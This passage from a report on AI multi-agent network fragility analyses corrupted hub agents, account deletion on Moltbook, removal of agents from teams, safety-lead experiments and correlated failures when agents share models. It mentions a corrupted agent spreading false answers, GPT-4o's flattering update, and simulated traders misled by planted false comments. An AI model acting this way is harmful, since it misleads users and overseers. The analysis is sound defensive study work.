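If x is the probability that the corrupted agent is the hub, the average for the star is 0.8x + 0.327(1 − x), which is below the mesh's 0.5 when x is less than about 0.37. If each of the five agents is equally likely to be corrupted, x is 0.2, so the star averages 0.42 and is safer than the mesh. The threshold for x depends on the chosen values. For example, it falls to about 0.26 with a stubbornness of 0.5.

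An attacker is unlikely to choose a target at random. Xie and colleagues point out that even an attacker who doesn't know the network's layout could infer from visible traffic which agent combines the others' work. If the attacker can then corrupt that agent, x is 1 and the mesh is much safer.

Adding honest agents helps in a mesh but not in a star with a corrupted hub. In a mesh of ten with one corrupted agent, the honest agents' confidence in the false answer falls from 0.5 to 0.31. In the star, it stays at 0.8 regardless of the number of workers, because each worker receives input only from the hub.

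Better judgment about whom to trust can also change which topology is safer. Suppose the honest hub learns to give a corrupted worker only 5 per cent of its trust. The average after a worker's corruption then drops to 0.09, and the star remains safer than the original mesh until x reaches about 0.58. But if every agent in the mesh can discount the corrupted agent equally well, the mesh's figure falls to 0.17, below the star's average of 0.23 for random corruption, because the star's workers still have no protection from a corrupted hub. With these values, the star is safer against random corruption only if its hub is better at recognising bad information than the agents in a mesh would be.

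## What happens when a central AI agent is removed?

If the planner at the centre of the shop's star stops working, it can't mislead anyone, but the other four agents lose their only link to one another. The shop will still get its orders only if another agent can do the planner's job. Most studies of such losses delete members from a network diagram and check how much of the network stays connected. A few experiments remove an agent from a working team and measure the results.

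### Random losses and targeted ones

*Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (Albert, Jeong and Barabási, 2000) compares two simulated networks with the same numbers of nodes and links. In one, links joined random pairs of nodes, so most nodes had about four links. The other grew one node at a time, and each new node was more likely to link to nodes that already had many links. This produced a few large hubs and many nodes with few links.

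When 5 per cent of the nodes in the uneven network failed at random, the average distance between the remaining nodes stayed the same. When Albert and colleagues removed the most connected nodes instead, the distance rose steeply and the network soon broke into fragments. In the even network, the choice of nodes made little difference.

A random failure rarely hits a hub because there are so few of them. For example, a network of 100 agents might have five hubs that all link to one another, with each hub also linked to 19 agents that have no other connection. If five of the 100 agents fail at random, there is a 77 per cent chance that every hub survives and the remaining 95 agents stay connected. If an attacker removes the five hubs instead, the remaining 95 agents have no connections.

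Albert and colleagues found the same pattern in maps of the internet and of part of the World Wide Web, and food webs also show it. In *Statistical mechanics of complex networks*, Albert and Barabási (2002) report that food webs broke apart after losing about 20 per cent of their species when the most connected were removed first, compared with an estimated 95 per cent when species were removed at random. They call the most connected species "keystone", a looser use of the word than Paine's.

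### Deleting accounts from Moltbook

Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum for AI agents, opened on 28 January 2026. People connect their agents to it, and the agents post and comment. In *Emergence of Fragility in LLM-Based Social Networks*, Sodano, Sciangula and colleagues (2026) collected 1.54 million comments and built a network of 39,924 accounts from them, with an arrow from each commenter to the account that wrote the post. An account's out-degree is the number of accounts whose posts it commented on, and its in-degree is the number of accounts that commented on its posts.

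They then deleted accounts from this network, either at random or starting with those that had the highest in-degree or out-degree. The table shows the size of the giant component afterwards, as a share of its original size.

| Accounts removed | At random | Highest in-degree first | Highest out-degree first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 98% | 75% |
| 5% | 94% | 73% | 59% |
| 10% | 86% | 64% | 45% |
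| 20% | 78% | 49% | 15% |

Removing 20 per cent of accounts limits the giant component to 80 per cent of the original network, so random removal cut off hardly any of the remaining accounts. Removing the 1 per cent with the highest out-degree, about 400 accounts, cut off almost a quarter of the network. The figures for random removal are probably accurate only to within a few percentage points, because they imply that removing 10 per cent of accounts cut off more of the remaining accounts than removing 20 per cent did.

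Sodano and colleagues also looked for a core by repeatedly discarding weakly connected accounts until each remaining account had ties to at least 102 others in the remaining group. This left 343 accounts, or 0.9 per cent of the total. Requiring eight ties was enough to remove at least half of all accounts. An account that comments heavily may fall outside the core, because members must have ties to other well-connected accounts. The study did not test the effect of removing only the core.

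Heavy commenters matter so much in this test because they are often the only link to an account that nobody else has commented on. The median account wrote one comment, while the most active wrote 120,969, about 8 per cent of all comments. Sodano and colleagues describe such accounts as pillars of the network's connectivity, but some of them may be producing spam.

In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) found that four accounts had written 32 per cent of the comments in an early sample, almost all of them on 5 February. When two or more of the four commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. Li concludes that someone was coordinating the accounts with a script. Deleting accounts like these would shrink the giant component, but the accounts they had commented on might lose nothing of value.

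Other studies of Moltbook also found a very uneven network. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) reports that the most active commenter reached 3,473 other accounts, while the most popular author received comments from 423. No account was in both the top 20 for commenting and the top 20 for attracting comments. The data included at most 100 comments per post, so they underestimate how many accounts the popular authors attracted.

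*MoltGraph* (2026) found that the top 1 per cent of accounts in a network of agents held 46 per cent of all betweenness but only about 10 to 12 per cent of the connections, so a few accounts acted as bridges much more than their share of connections would suggest. But *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) found that the giant component was about as large as the number of links per account would predict. The uneven distribution of links may therefore explain much of Moltbook's connectivity, without any special organisation among the agents.

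The studies disagree on how often accounts responded to each other. Price and colleagues found that 1 per cent of links went both ways, while Holtz (2026), in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, found 19.7 per cent. Part of the difference is probably because Price and colleagues counted only comments made directly on posts, whereas Holtz counted any comment that replied to another account's content.

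### How autonomous were the accounts?

*When Agents Talk* (2026) reports that a person writes the files that set a Moltbook agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. The agent's software prompts it to check the forum at regular intervals. Li used this regular timing to estimate how many accounts ran by themselves. For each account with at least five posts, Li divided the standard deviation of the time gaps between posts by the average gap. The result is close to zero for an agent that posts on a strict schedule.

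By this measure, 15.3 per cent of the 9,838 accounts looked autonomous (below 0.5) and 54.8 per cent looked as if people were prompting them (above 1). The remaining 29.9 per cent were unclear.

However, irregular timing is weak evidence that a person is operating an account. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, found that 99 of the 100 most active lasting accounts were irregular, and many acted more than once a minute. They attribute this to scripts that work in bursts, because no person could keep up that pace.

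Li tried to check the method using a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents. In one passage, Li reports that accounts with irregular timing returned first, as expected if people were running them. In another, Li says that scheduled agents resumed before their owners did. The two passages conflict, so the shutdown doesn't establish how many agents were autonomous.

Dozens of agents could disappear together if one owner left. Moltbook claimed to have 1.5 million agents, and Li cites a finding by the security company Wiz that they belonged to about 17,000 human accounts, an average of 88 each. Sodano and colleagues' test does not cover an owner leaving, because it removes accounts at random or by their number of connections.

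### What deletion from a graph leaves out

Sodano and colleagues ignored the direction of comments when they measured the giant component. It contained 99.9 per cent of accounts before any removal, but only 33.5 per cent could all reach one another when direction was taken into account. The test therefore gives little evidence of how far a message could travel.

The deletions also leave every other tie unchanged, as in the mandrill simulation. On Moltbook, other accounts may have adjusted when the four heavy commenters stopped. The four accounts' share of comments fell from 32.1 to 0.5 per cent, and Li reports that new heavy commenters partly filled the gap. But one of these was already posting on 5 February, the day of the four accounts' burst, so not all of the new activity was a response to their absence.

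Many of the accounts in such a network may already be inactive. Zerhoudi and colleagues tracked 53,809 accounts with at least five posts or comments over 40 days, and 92.7 per cent had gone silent at least two days before the period ended. A graph built from all past comments still shows these accounts as connected.

Agents can also be connected without working together. In 85.6 per cent of Moltbook discussions with comments, no comment received a reply, and 91.4 per cent of authors never commented under their own posts. *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (2026) argues that discussions dominated by hubs hinder collective behaviour. If so, removing a hub could disconnect a network without making it work worse.

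### Taking an agent out of a working team

Experiments on teams with a task to complete measure harm better. *Agents that Matter* (2026) removed agents from teams that wrote programs, made plans or did office work, and calculated each agent's Shapley value. This is the effect of removing the agent, averaged over different combinations of other agents already missing.

The averaging matters when two agents can do the same job. Suppose the shop had two collectors, either of which could fetch the sales figures. Removing one would cause no loss, but removing both would stop all the work. The Shapley value assigns half of the loss to each, whereas removing only one agent at a time would make both look useless.

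Removing an agent lowered success in 91 per cent of the 80 cases. In every team with an orchestrator (an agent that directs the others), removing the orchestrator did the most harm, lowering the success score by 0.16 to 0.34. But the largest losses overall, 0.62 and 0.64, came from removing the programmer from coding teams without an orchestrator, so an agent with a scarce skill can be a keystone without being a hub.

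Results can suffer even when another agent takes over the missing work. *PublicAgent* (2025) removed one specialist at a time from a team that answers questions using public data, and left the orchestrator to do that specialist's work. Judges compared the resulting reports with those of the full team. Across five models, teams without their analysis agent lost 76 to 100 per cent of the comparisons, and teams without the agent that finds data lost 79.5 to 98 per cent. These figures measure how often the full team's reports were judged better, not how much better they were.

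Some teams of AI agents perform better after losing a member. *Toward Expert Investment Teams*, a 2026 study, measured a team of trading agents by its Sharpe ratio, which compares an investment's return with its risk. The full team's ratio was between 0.54 and 0.90 in five settings. Removing the technical analyst lowered the ratio by 0.40 to 0.66 in four of them. Removing any one of four other agents, such as the one that followed the news, raised it by 0.12 to 0.50 in all five.

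These experiments compare a complete team with a smaller one, but starting with a smaller team may be less disruptive than suddenly losing an agent. A crash in the middle of a task could also leave half-finished work that no other agent can complete. *MA-Mesh* (2026) simulates such crashes by cutting off agents while they work.

The loss of a central agent is harder to interpret outside experiments. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that activity in a July 2026 incident involving OpenAI's agents fell after all the identified coordinators' runs had ended, but many other runs had also ended and the work was yielding little.

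### Naming a safety lead

The closest counterpart to macaque policing comes from an experiment that added a role instead of removing one. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied teams of eight programmers with a project manager as the hub. In one task, the team wrote software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient.

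No program could meet both the safety and cost goals. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Treating 27 of those 28 and discharging everyone else would cost an average of $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to decide how much safety to give up to save money.

Ordinary teams usually caught fewer cases than a single agent running on the same model. Srinivasan and colleagues then had the manager name one programmer as safety lead, with responsibility for the whole program and permission to change any file. In another version, the manager also wrote a document describing the safety requirements.

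| Change in share of sepsis cases caught, compared with an ordinary team (percentage points) | Single agent | Team with safety lead | Team with safety lead and document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | +59.5 | +78.9 | +84.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +35.7 | +23.1 | +29.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +34.8 | +37.6 | +36.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.9 | +15.9 | +19.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | +4.7 | −0.6 | +10.9 |

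Across the five models, the safety lead raised the share of cases caught by about 26 percentage points. Neither telling every programmer to take responsibility for safety nor having agents review each other's work reliably helped. In ordinary teams, agents tended to stay within their own part of the job, so they often failed to test the complete program or left its problems for others to fix.

Srinivasan and colleagues used another model to check the records for three behaviours: testing the complete program, noticing missed cases, and trying to fix them. Differences in these behaviours accounted for 76 per cent of the safety lead's benefit. This evidence is weaker because the researchers assigned the safety lead at random but only observed the behaviours.

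The benefit also depended on the task. When teams built a program to recommend news articles, a safety lead reduced the share of misinformation by 1.5 points, which was not statistically significant. Adding the safety document brought the reduction to 8.5 points. In consulting tasks, an independent ethics lead helped teams running on Opus 4.1 score higher on ethics than a single agent.

A program can score higher on safety in the sepsis task without being better, since one that treated everybody would catch every case. Part of what the safety lead changed was the balance between safety and cost.

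Like a policing macaque, the safety lead had the authority to intervene in what others were doing. This comparison was in one way better controlled than the Georgia experiment, because both versions of the team had nine agents running on the same model. The difference therefore came from the role and the instructions that created it. But this experiment did not remove a safety lead from a team that had come to rely on one. Such a team might do worse than one that never had a lead, or the manager might give the job to another copy of the same model.

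## What happens when many agents depend on the same model?

If the shop's planner crashes, the software can start another copy, but if the model behind the planner fails, every copy fails too. The diagram of messages leaves out the model, so you need a second diagram to find this danger: the dependency network, which links agents to the models, cloud services and tools they need.

### The dependency network

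Suppose five agents in four organisations rely on two models, two cloud regions (groups of data centres in one area) and three tools.

| Agent | Model | Cloud region | Tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop's forecaster | A | East | Sales database |
| Shop's checker | A | East | Sales database |
| Supplier's order agent | B | East | Payment service |
| Hospital's booking agent | A | West | Patient calendar |
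| Insurer's claims agent | B | West | Payment service |

In the dependency network, an arrow runs from each model, region or tool to every agent that relies on it. A fault in model A stops both of the shop's agents and the hospital's booking agent, although the shop and the hospital have never exchanged a message. A power cut in the East region stops the shop's agents and the supplier's. If the payment service fails, the supplier and the insurer each lose an agent.

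Each agent needs all three of its dependencies. If each dependency works 99.9 per cent of the time and they fail independently, the agent can work at most about 99.7 per cent of the time. The models have dependencies of their own, so models A and B could fail together if they run in the same data centre.

Researchers including Hammond and colleagues have warned about networks of similar agents. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) summarises the concerns. Such agents may all react at once to the same information, spread errors they share, or oversee each other badly. The shop's checker, which runs on the same model as the forecaster, is an example of the last problem.

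### How a shared fault changes the odds

If ten agents each fail on 1 per cent of tasks and decide by majority vote, the result is wrong when six or more fail on the same task. If their failures are independent, the probability that six particular agents all fail is 0.01⁶, or one in a trillion. There are 210 ways to choose six agents out of ten, so the chance of a wrong result is about 2 in 10 billion.

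If a tenth of each agent's failures come from a fault in the shared model, each agent still fails 1 per cent of the time, but all ten fail together on one task in 1,000.

| | Independent failures | One-tenth from the shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures per task | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance that at least one agent fails | 9.6% | 8.7% |
| Chance that six or more fail | 2 in 10 billion | 1 in 1,000 |
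| Correlation between two agents' failures | 0 | 0.1 |

A team that handles 1,000 tasks a day would lose its majority about once in 13,500 years in the first case and about once a day in the second. Testing the agents one at a time would not reveal the difference. Even testing two agents together would show a correlation of only 0.1, which is easy to dismiss. The chance that at least one agent fails is lower in the second case, because some of the failures happen at the same time.

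### Outages, faulty updates and similar judgement

Agents that share a model can fail together because the model is unavailable, because an update has made it worse, or because it is working normally and leads them all to the same wrong conclusion.

Outages are the best-documented problem for agents that depend on the same model. On 23 July 2026, some users of ChatGPT, the programming tool Codex and OpenAI's API (the connection through which other companies' software uses its models) had errors over almost seven hours. OpenAI (2026) traced the problem to an infrastructure provider whose maintenance system had removed network routes by mistake. Service began to recover after about three and a half hours. The provider's automatic defences against cyberattack then switched on in other regions and blocked traffic, which caused a second wave of errors. OpenAI does not report how many users were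 affected.

Using several models from one company may not help. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic reported errors across Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5, Mythos 5.2 and other models. The errors lasted 78 minutes, according to IsAIDownNow's *Claude problems on 23 November 2026* (2026). Tools can also fail for many agents at once. For about three hours on 20 July, a partial outage at the code-hosting site GitHub disrupted ChatGPT and Codex tasks that relied on it, according to the service tracker Pingoru (2026).

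Different companies' services have also failed at nearly the same time. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had problems on the morning of 3 September. OpenAI blamed a routing error that lasted about 34 minutes, and Anthropic blamed an infrastructure issue. SpaceXAI, which develops Grok, reported an outage at its computing centre in Memphis. In *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, eWeek calculated that all three services were affected at once for 93 minutes. This overlap was longer than OpenAI's routing error, perhaps because OpenAI recorded a second period of errors later.

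None of the companies has confirmed a common cause. ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on* mentions speculation on social media that people who couldn't use Claude or Grok had overloaded ChatGPT. That would make ChatGPT's failure part of a cascade, but OpenAI's explanation doesn't support that speculation.

An update can disrupt a service without changing the model. On 25 July 2026, a configuration update stopped an internal OpenAI service from retrieving user data, which disrupted ChatGPT, Codex and the API for 51 minutes. According to OpenAI (2026), engineers reversed the update, but an automated system reapplied it, causing another 34 minutes of errors. The Next Web's *OpenAI hit by another outage as ChatGPT, Codex, and APIs stumble together* (2026) counted this as the company's fourth disruption in four days.

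A faulty model update is harder to notice than an outage, since the model keeps answering. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, excessively flattering. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. This case involved people chatting with the model, so it doesn't show how a faulty update would affect a team of agents.

Agents that make similar judgements can cause a collective failure even when none of them is faulty. The best-known precedent involves older trading software. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) cites the Flash Crash of 2010, when algorithms that followed similar rules briefly erased nearly $1 trillion in market value. For language models, the evidence comes from experiments.

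### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Two models that are both right will give the same answer, so overall agreement is a poor measure of shared mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) therefore looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. They compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. Models picking among the wrong options at random would agree a third of the time, but the average pair chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. In a second set of 349 models, mostly answering questions with ten options, the average was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent by chance.

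Matching errors were more strongly linked to high accuracy than to a shared developer. In the set of 71 models, the researchers' regression predicts that when two models of average accuracy from different companies are both wrong, they will give the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. A shared developer adds two percentage points. If the models come from different companies but are both one standard deviation more accurate than average, the prediction rises to about 74 per cent. One reason may be that accurate models fail mainly on difficult questions, where one wrong option is especially plausible. Kim, Garg and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers as equally plausible.

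Some models may also have undisclosed links. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both missed, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

Shared errors reduce the value of a second opinion. If k judges have an average correlation φ between their errors, they are worth roughly this many independent judges:

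k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.391 among nine models, which makes them worth about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise that number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 5.1 per cent of items, but if their errors had been independent, this would have been expected on fewer than one item in the whole test. In about half of the errors on these items, the models saw a contradiction where the official answer had none, so they seem to share a tendency to see contradictions.

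Copies of one model are even less independent. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found that ten agents using the same model were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. The group was right 67.6 per cent of the time, no better than a single agent at 70.2 per cent.

Correlations between the errors of pairs of models do not determine how often a whole group fails together. Suppose three models each get 20 of 100 questions wrong, and every pair shares ten of those errors. If all the pairs share the same ten, no method of choosing among the three answers can get more than 90 questions right. If each pair shares a different ten, at least one model is right on every question. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) studied 67 models and found that, on open-ended tasks such as mathematics and programming, all of them failed together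 2.5 to 8.3 times as often as estimated from pairs. On multiple-choice questions, at least one model was nearly always right, probably in part because some models guess correctly.

Choosing a model from another family (a series of related models) makes errors less correlated, but may barely reduce the number that two models share. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested 15 models with downloadable weights. They measured how often both models in a pair accept the same false claim:

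p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. The first term is the overlap that would occur by chance. The researchers identified what a model treated as true with probes, simple classifiers that read its internal activity. With one type of probe, the average correlation was 0.36 between models in the same family and 0.26 between models from different families, but the rate of shared errors was only slightly lower across families, at 8.9 per cent compared with 9.8 per cent within them. With another type of probe, the rate was higher across families, at 8.9 per cent compared with 8.4 per cent.

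The formula shows how this can happen. If two models each accept 20 per cent of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, they make the same error on 9.8 per cent of those claims. Replacing one of them with a model that is equally accurate but lowers the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2 per cent. If the replacement accepts 26 per cent of false claims, however, the rate returns to 9.8 per cent.

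Some shared errors can be detected without an answer key because the models contradict themselves. For example, two models that both accept that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72 must have made the same mistake. But if both accept only the false statement, their agreement looks the same as agreement on a correct answer. Gorbett and colleagues compared models' text answers and found that, after adjusting for a tendency to answer yes, contradictions exposed between 30 and 78 per cent of the shared errors.

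*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that a claim that models agree too much needs a baseline for how much agreement to expect, and that different reasonable baselines and sets of models can drastically change the conclusion. In forecasting, for example, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions about events had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. But two forecasters who answered 50 per cent to every question would have a correlation of 1, because both would be wrong by the same amount in the same direction each time. Some of the correlation therefore reflects events that were hard to predict rather than a shared bias.

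When several organisations assess the same people, correlated judgements can lead all of them to reject the same person. Kim, Garg and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interviewed a quarter of the applicants for a job. If the firms chose independently at random, only 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview. When the firms used different language models to rank real résumés, about 20 per cent got none, though some of these applicants may have been unsuitable. If every firm used the same model with the same job description, 75 per cent would get none.

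However, more correlation did not always lead to worse hiring. In another simulation, where each firm hired one person, firms hired the best candidates most reliably when they used recent models. These models were more correlated than a random selection, but also more accurate.

### Language-model traders in a simulated market

Ross and colleagues argue that the same combination of accuracy and correlation can make a financial market riskier. They split each trader's action into two parts. One part responds to the gap between an asset's price and its true value, and so pushes the price in the right direction. The rest is a residual, which may come from recent price trends, a news story or a habit of the model. If N traders have residuals with variance σ² and average correlation ρ, the variance of their average residual is:

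(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The first term shrinks as more traders join. The second doesn't, so it sets a floor.

To estimate this floor, the researchers gave seven models the same 64 trading scenarios. A single model's residual had a variance of 0.021 and the floor was 0.010, so adding traders like these could remove only about half of the variance. Pairs of more capable models had more similar residuals, but sharing a developer made no significant difference.

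This is weaker evidence of danger than it may seem. The residual includes sensible reactions to other information in the scenario, such as analysts' opinions, so capable models may agree because they interpret that information well. The analysis also counts 21 pairs as separate observations, though they come from only seven models.

The researchers then simulated a market with a single asset over 100 rounds. Its true value rose from 100 to 120 after a third of the rounds and fell to 90 after two-thirds. Copies of one language model replaced a growing share of traders who bought and sold at random. The more copies there were, the closer the price stayed to the true value. When all the traders were copies of one model, the average gap was about 1.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gemini did best because it traded most aggressively when the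 price was wrong.

False information reversed the benefit. In another version, every agent read eight comments each round claiming that the displayed estimate of the asset's value was 25 to 30 per cent too high and telling agents to trade on a lower figure. In markets with only language models, the gap between price and true value was then five to seven times as large as with random traders. When the comments were neutral, all of the agents' trades moved the price in the right direction. With the false comments, the share fell to 68 per cent for Gemini, 54 per cent for Haiku and 42 per cent for Sonnet, the most capable of the three.

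The simulation gives good evidence that a shared false input can turn helpful traders into harmful ones, but weaker evidence that better models make the system riskier. Each market contained copies of one model, so similarity between different capable models could not have affected the result. Three models are also too few to separate the effect of capability from that of other differences, such as how readily each model follows instructions. Real traders would have different sources of information, and some could profit by betting against the rest.

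### The argument for a floor under systemic risk

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, extend the idea of a floor to any large group of agents that share a model. Both work in the US Federal Reserve System, but the views are their own. They write the harm from agent k as:

Lₖ = aₖJ + ξₖ

J is the shared shock, such as a bad model update. It equals M with probability p and is otherwise zero. The loading aₖ measures how strongly the shock affects agent k. The harm from that agent's own separate failures is ξₖ, which has mean μ.

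They measure risk by the average harm per agent in the worst 5 per cent of periods. As the number of agents grows, their separate failures average out to μ, but the shared shock still hits all of them. If the average loading is 1 and p is at most 5 per cent, the risk approaches:

Mp/0.05 + μ

In their example, M is 1, p is 3 per cent and μ is 0.15. The shock occurs in three-fifths of the worst periods, so the floor is 0.6 + 0.15 = 0.75. The average harm over all periods is 0.18. If the same shocks struck each agent independently, a very large group would suffer harm close to 0.18 in every period, including the worst.

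For irreversible harm, such as a payment that nobody can recall, they conclude that only preventing the action or exposing fewer agents to the shock lowers the floor. Reviewing actions afterwards does not lower it in their analysis, because they assume that review always comes too late.

The floor can also rise when agents respond to one another. If each agent's harm includes a fraction λ of the average harm from the others, the floor is multiplied by 1/(1 − λ). If λ is 0.6, the floor rises from 0.75 to 1.875.

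Agents on different models can also have a floor if they defer to each other more under stress. In one example with no shared shock to the agents themselves, λ rises from 0.1 in normal periods to 0.6 in bad ones. Average harm is 0.17, but harm in the worst 5 per cent of periods is 0.29. Nobody has tested whether AI agents become more deferential under stress. Nagaraj and Lee cite an experiment by Hansen and Lee in which language models followed their own information 61 to 97 per cent of the time, compared with 46 to 51 per cent for finance professionals, which suggests that the models were not especially deferential in ordinary conditions.

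The mathematics is sound, but much of the conclusion follows directly from the assumptions. If a shock hits every agent at once, adding more agents can't dilute it. It is harder to establish how large and how frequent such shocks are. Agents on one model may have different tools and instructions, so a flaw that ruins one agent's work may not affect another's. A widely used model might also fail less often than the alternatives if its developer tests it more thoroughly. Nagaraj and Lee chose their numbers for illustration, and they point out that there may have been at most one real event from which to estimate them.

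An organisation can measure how concentrated its own agents are on the same models. Nagaraj and Lee propose a Herfindahl index, which squares each model's share of the agents and adds up the results. Ten agents on one model score 1, and five on each of two models score 0.5. An index based on models alone may not reflect shared infrastructure. After the September outage, SpaceXAI apologised to "compute partners" that use its machines, and ITPro reports a deal to rent out all the capacity of its Colossus 1 data centre. An organisation could therefore split its agents evenly between two companies' models and still have all of them depend on the same data centre.

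## Which network metrics predict fragility?

Removing or corrupting agents in an experiment is slow and expensive, whereas most network metrics need only a diagram of who is connected to whom. If metrics could identify keystones, a company could learn which agents to protect before anything went wrong. A metric that predicts fragility should rank possible losses in advance by how much harm they would do, and do so better than a simple measure of size or activity, such as a bank's total assets or the number of messages an agent sends.

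### Nine agents and three candidates

In a hypothetical network of nine agents, eight form two groups of four, and every group member exchanges messages with the other three. The ninth agent, x, links the groups by exchanging messages with one member of each. These two members are connectors, and the other six are ordinary members.

| | x | A connector | An ordinary member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree (number of links) | 2 | 4 | 3 |
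| Betweenness (pairs of other agents whose shortest path runs through it) | 16 | 15 | 0 |
| Eigenvector centrality (connector = 1) | 0.63 | 1 | 0.85 |
| Core number | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Giant component after its removal | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| Spectral radius after its removal (3.18 before) | 3.00 | 3.09 | 3.10 |

Degree ranks the connectors highest. Betweenness ranks x highest, because all 16 pairs with one agent in each group communicate through x. Each connector lies between 15 pairs, since it links the other three members of its group to the five agents outside. Eigenvector centrality and core number both rank x last.

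If the two groups need each other's work, losing x does the most harm, since no other removal leaves such small pieces. But removing x hardly affects whether an error can keep circulating. Each group alone has a spectral radius of 3, so removing x lowers the network's spectral radius only from 3.18 to 3.00. With an adoption chance of 0.2 and a correction rate of 0.5, an error could grow with or without x.

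The ranking changes again if an agent is corrupted. Suppose each agent that adopts a false claim gets one chance to convince each neighbour. The average number of other agents that the claim reaches then depends on where it starts:

| Chance of convincing a neighbour | Starts at x | Starts at a connector | Starts at an ordinary member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.73 | 1.09 | 0.89 |
| 50% | 3.25 | 3.56 | 3.23 |
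| 90% | 7.19 | 7.13 | 7.12 |

When claims rarely convince anyone, x is the least dangerous place for a claim to start. When claims nearly always convince, the starting point hardly matters, though x is the most dangerous by a tiny margin.

Suppose eight of the nine agents run on the same foundation model. A fault in that model could disable all eight at once, but every number in these tables would be the same if all nine agents ran on different models.

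### Degree and betweenness

Degree suits corruption that travels a single step, because an agent's out-degree is the number of others that its false message reaches directly. Betweenness suits the removal of a bridge. Its full formula is:

C(i) = Σ σₛₜ(i) / σₛₜ

Here σₛₜ is the number of shortest paths between members s and t, and σₛₜ(i) is the number of those that pass through i. The sum covers all pairs of other members. If two shortest paths join a pair, a member on only one of them gets half a point from that pair.

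The Moltbook deletions seem to support out-degree, but that test did not compare it with the number of comments an account wrote.

In banking, members with high degree often have high betweenness too. *Interbank markets and multiplex networks* (2015) found that the Italian banks with the most overnight lending links also had the highest betweenness. But apart from three banks, centrality in overnight lending was only very weakly related to centrality in long-term lending. A metric calculated from one kind of connection can therefore be a poor guide to a member's centrality in another.

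*Epidemics of Liquidity Shortages in Interbank Markets* (2016) simulated how a shortage of cash spreads and found that degree and core number explained a bank's own chance of distress better than betweenness did. Banks that borrowed from many others got into distress more often, and banks that lent to many did so less often. A bank's position in the network mattered most when few banks were in distress at the start. However, a bank that often gets into distress does not necessarily spread it to others.

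### The k-core

Sodano and colleagues looked for a k-core on Moltbook. A k-core is what remains of a network after repeatedly removing every member with fewer than k links. A member's core number is the highest k at which it remains. In the nine-agent network, x drops out when k is 3. When k is 4, the ordinary members drop out first, which leaves the connectors with too few links, so they drop out too.

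In *Identifying influential spreaders in complex networks*, Kitsak, Gallos and colleagues (2010) simulated epidemics on four real networks, including 3.4 million members of the blogging site LiveJournal and patients in Swedish hospitals. When an epidemic started from one person, that person's core number predicted the epidemic's size better than degree did, and betweenness was the worst predictor of the three. Many hubs were at the edge of the network, where their neighbours had few onward connections, so epidemics that started there had fewer routes to spread than those that started in the core.

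Core number predicted spread better than degree only in some conditions. When an epidemic started from several people at once, it spread further from those with the highest degree than from those with the highest core number, because members of the core tend to be close together and reach the same people. When Kitsak and colleagues shuffled the links while keeping everyone's degree the same, the hubs all moved into the core, so core number contained no more information than degree.

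Another objection is that a close-knit group can have a high core number even if it has little contact with anyone else. *Core-like groups result in invalidation of identifying super-spreader by k-shell decomposition* (2014) argues that such groups can make the method fail to identify super-spreaders. In the nine-agent network, ordinary members and connectors have the same core number, although only the connectors have a link outside their group.

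The k-core may be better suited to removal when members support one another. Morone, Del Ferraro and Makse (2018), in *The k-core as a predictor of structural collapse in mutualistic ecosystems*, studied a model of plants and the animals that pollinate them. They simplified it so that a partner either helps fully or not at all. A species then survives only if it has enough surviving partners, and working out who survives is the same as finding a k-core. The number of partners needed is roughly:

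K = αs(γ + d) / (γ − d)²

In the model, γ is the strength of the benefit between partners, d is the death rate, s measures competition within a species, and α determines how quickly extra partners stop helping. K rises as γ falls, and the model predicts total collapse once K exceeds the highest core number in the network.

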